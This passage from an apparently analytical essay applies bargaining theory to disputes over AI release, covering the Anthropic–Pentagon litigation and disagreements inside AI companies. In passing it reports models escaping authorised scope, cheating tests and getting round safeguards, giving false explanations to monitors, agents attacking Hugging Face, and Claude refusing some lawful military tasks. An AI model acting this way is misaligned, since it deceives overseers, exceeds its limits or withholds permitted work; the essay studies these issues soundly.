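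The running example shows why this matters. Suppose Anthropic needs a 0.95 probability that an autonomous weapon will work as intended, the Pentagon needs only 0.80, and both put the probability at 0.90. They disagree, with the developer now the more cautious side. A pass on the earlier test would raise both to 0.988 and settle the matter. On surveillance, suppose Anthropic loses 50 if the system works and 400 if it fails. Its expected value is

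−50*p* − 400(1 − *p*),

which is negative whatever the value of *p*. There is no release threshold, so no test result could change its answer.

Even the argument about weapons was only partly technical. Anthropic also said that such weapons need proper oversight, which depends on rules and people as well as on the model. The Pentagon wanted the right to decide for itself whether Claude was ready to control weapons, which it could demand without believing that Claude was ready. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". Amodei replied, in effect, that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

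The Pentagon's own worry about reliability was that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary favourable to the Pentagon, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work. But a developer that can update a model can also add new restrictions later. Even if the two sides agreed on today's limits, the Pentagon might doubt that Anthropic would keep to them, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

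### Where the Pentagon litigation stands

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| 2026 | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Judge Rita Lin rules for Anthropic on 26 March | The court refuses to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Late summer | Lin finds the designation unlawful in August | The court upholds the designation by two votes to one on 25 September |
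| Autumn | Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September | Anthropic asks for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposes it on 18 November |

The two results are compatible because the laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case required the government to point to an adversary that might sabotage a system. Lin found no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". The law before the Washington court does not require the company to have bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority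 said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her point also matters for the theory of disclosure, because contractors have a reason to keep quiet about their limits if stating them openly counts as a risk.

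The dispute has hurt both sides. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and in April the appeals court described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". During a war, the Pentagon had to start removing a system it was already using. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic's lawyers said was hard to reconcile with calling it a security risk.

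The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government saw no legal question important enough for the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Each side has won in one court, so both can still be optimistic. They would also find it hard to compromise, because a contract either lets the Pentagon decide on every lawful use or doesn't.

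Sacks denied that the Fable order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. Whether or not he was right, the dispute had already damaged relations by the time officials heard about the bypass, and officials who distrust a company give less weight to its assurances.

### Disagreement inside the companies

Some disputes about release never reach an overseer. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", a Reuters story based on *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting.

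On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their newest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. One concern in the report, as summarised by Daily Sabah, is that training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat and to get round its safeguards. The other is that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning, or give false explanations that satisfy the people who monitor them.

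Some employees thought researchers could solve the problems, others wanted to keep the models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports that one option was to offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

Colleagues at one company can see much the same test results, so private information should matter less among them than between a developer and an outside overseer, though it may still matter, as it may have at NASA. They may also have different stakes, since some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. But false explanations make it especially hard to settle the argument with evidence. If an unsafe model can produce records that look as clean as a safe model's, the company can learn little from clean records, and each person's view depends mostly on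 what they already believed.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the OpenAI agents responsible were being tested at the time.

In the running example, a system has no effect unless the developer releases it. Suppose instead that an unsafe system used only in-house does the public a quarter of the harm it would do if released, or 475, and that in-house use brings the public no benefit. An overseer that puts the probability of safety at 0.90 now expects −100 from release, −47.5 from internal use and 0 if nobody uses the system. It prefers internal use to release, but would rather stop the system altogether. At a probability of 0.94, it expects −20 from release and −28.5 from internal use, so it prefers release to internal use but still dislikes both. An overseer that can only block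 releases may therefore miss much of the danger.

Both companies said they were being careful. OpenAI told Axios that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and according to Business Today it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so that it could strengthen security. These are the companies' own statements, and the employees' side is uncertain too. Two dozen unnamed people may not represent companies with thousands of staff, and worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter.

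The argument continued in late November. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes US Representative Greg Casar, who said that the public should hear directly from the employees, which would give outsiders some of the information that companies now keep to themselves. A day before the Axios report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked member states to agree within a year on a framework with common approaches to testing and independent oversight, according to Business Standard.

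### What four cases can show about the theory

| Case | What differed | Main costs | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The reading of a shared finding, the baseline and trust | 18 days offline, more blocked harmless requests, lost trust abroad | A new classifier and promises about future models |
| GPT-5.6 | Who should choose the customers; possibly views of cyber risk | A later public launch | OpenAI's acceptance of a limited preview |
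| Pentagon | Values on surveillance, reliability on weapons, and who decides | Cancelled contracts, replacement of Claude, more than eight months in court | Nothing by late November |
| Inside companies | The reading of unreliable tests; possibly the weight of profit | A shelved release | A decision on one model, but not on the wider question |

The cases fit several parts of the theory. In the Fable dispute, both sides had seen the main finding and still disagreed, which can happen when they differ on how likely a safe system is to produce it. The settlement reduced the risk while keeping most of the benefit, but it came only after both sides had spent resources on a contest. OpenAI conceded when a contest looked less promising, though nobody had shown that its view of safety had changed. Part of the Pentagon dispute was about values, which no safety test could have settled.

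The theory of mutual optimism fits the cases less well. Anthropic complied with the Fable order within hours, although at least one lawyer thought the company had a good case. Before the order, Anthropic and officials may each have expected the other to give in, but the 90-minute deadline or the earlier mistrust could equally explain why they failed to agree. The Pentagon dispute looks more like the standard model of litigation, in which two confident sides go to court, but a conflict of values or doubts about each other's promises could have led them there without any optimism.

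These four cases don't show which explanation is right. Outsiders don't know how likely either side thought it was that a system was safe, or that it would win. Public statements are a poor guide, because both sides benefit from sounding sure. We also don't know whether officials were right about Fable. Even if there was no known disaster before 12 June, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the model had been in use for only three days. Anthropic had changed the safeguards by the time the model returned.

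The cases are not independent either. All four involve American companies, three involve Anthropic, and the Fable order probably influenced the outcome for GPT-5.6. They provide little evidence of how an overseer working under a settled approval law would behave.

Reporters also notice conflicts more than agreements. If both sides were optimistic in eight of every ten public disputes, that would support the theory only if they were optimistic less often in the disputes they settled quietly, and data on those settlements is missing. For example, when officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, a developer and an overseer had agreed on a limited release of a dangerous model. The approval became widely known only because of the quarrel that followed.
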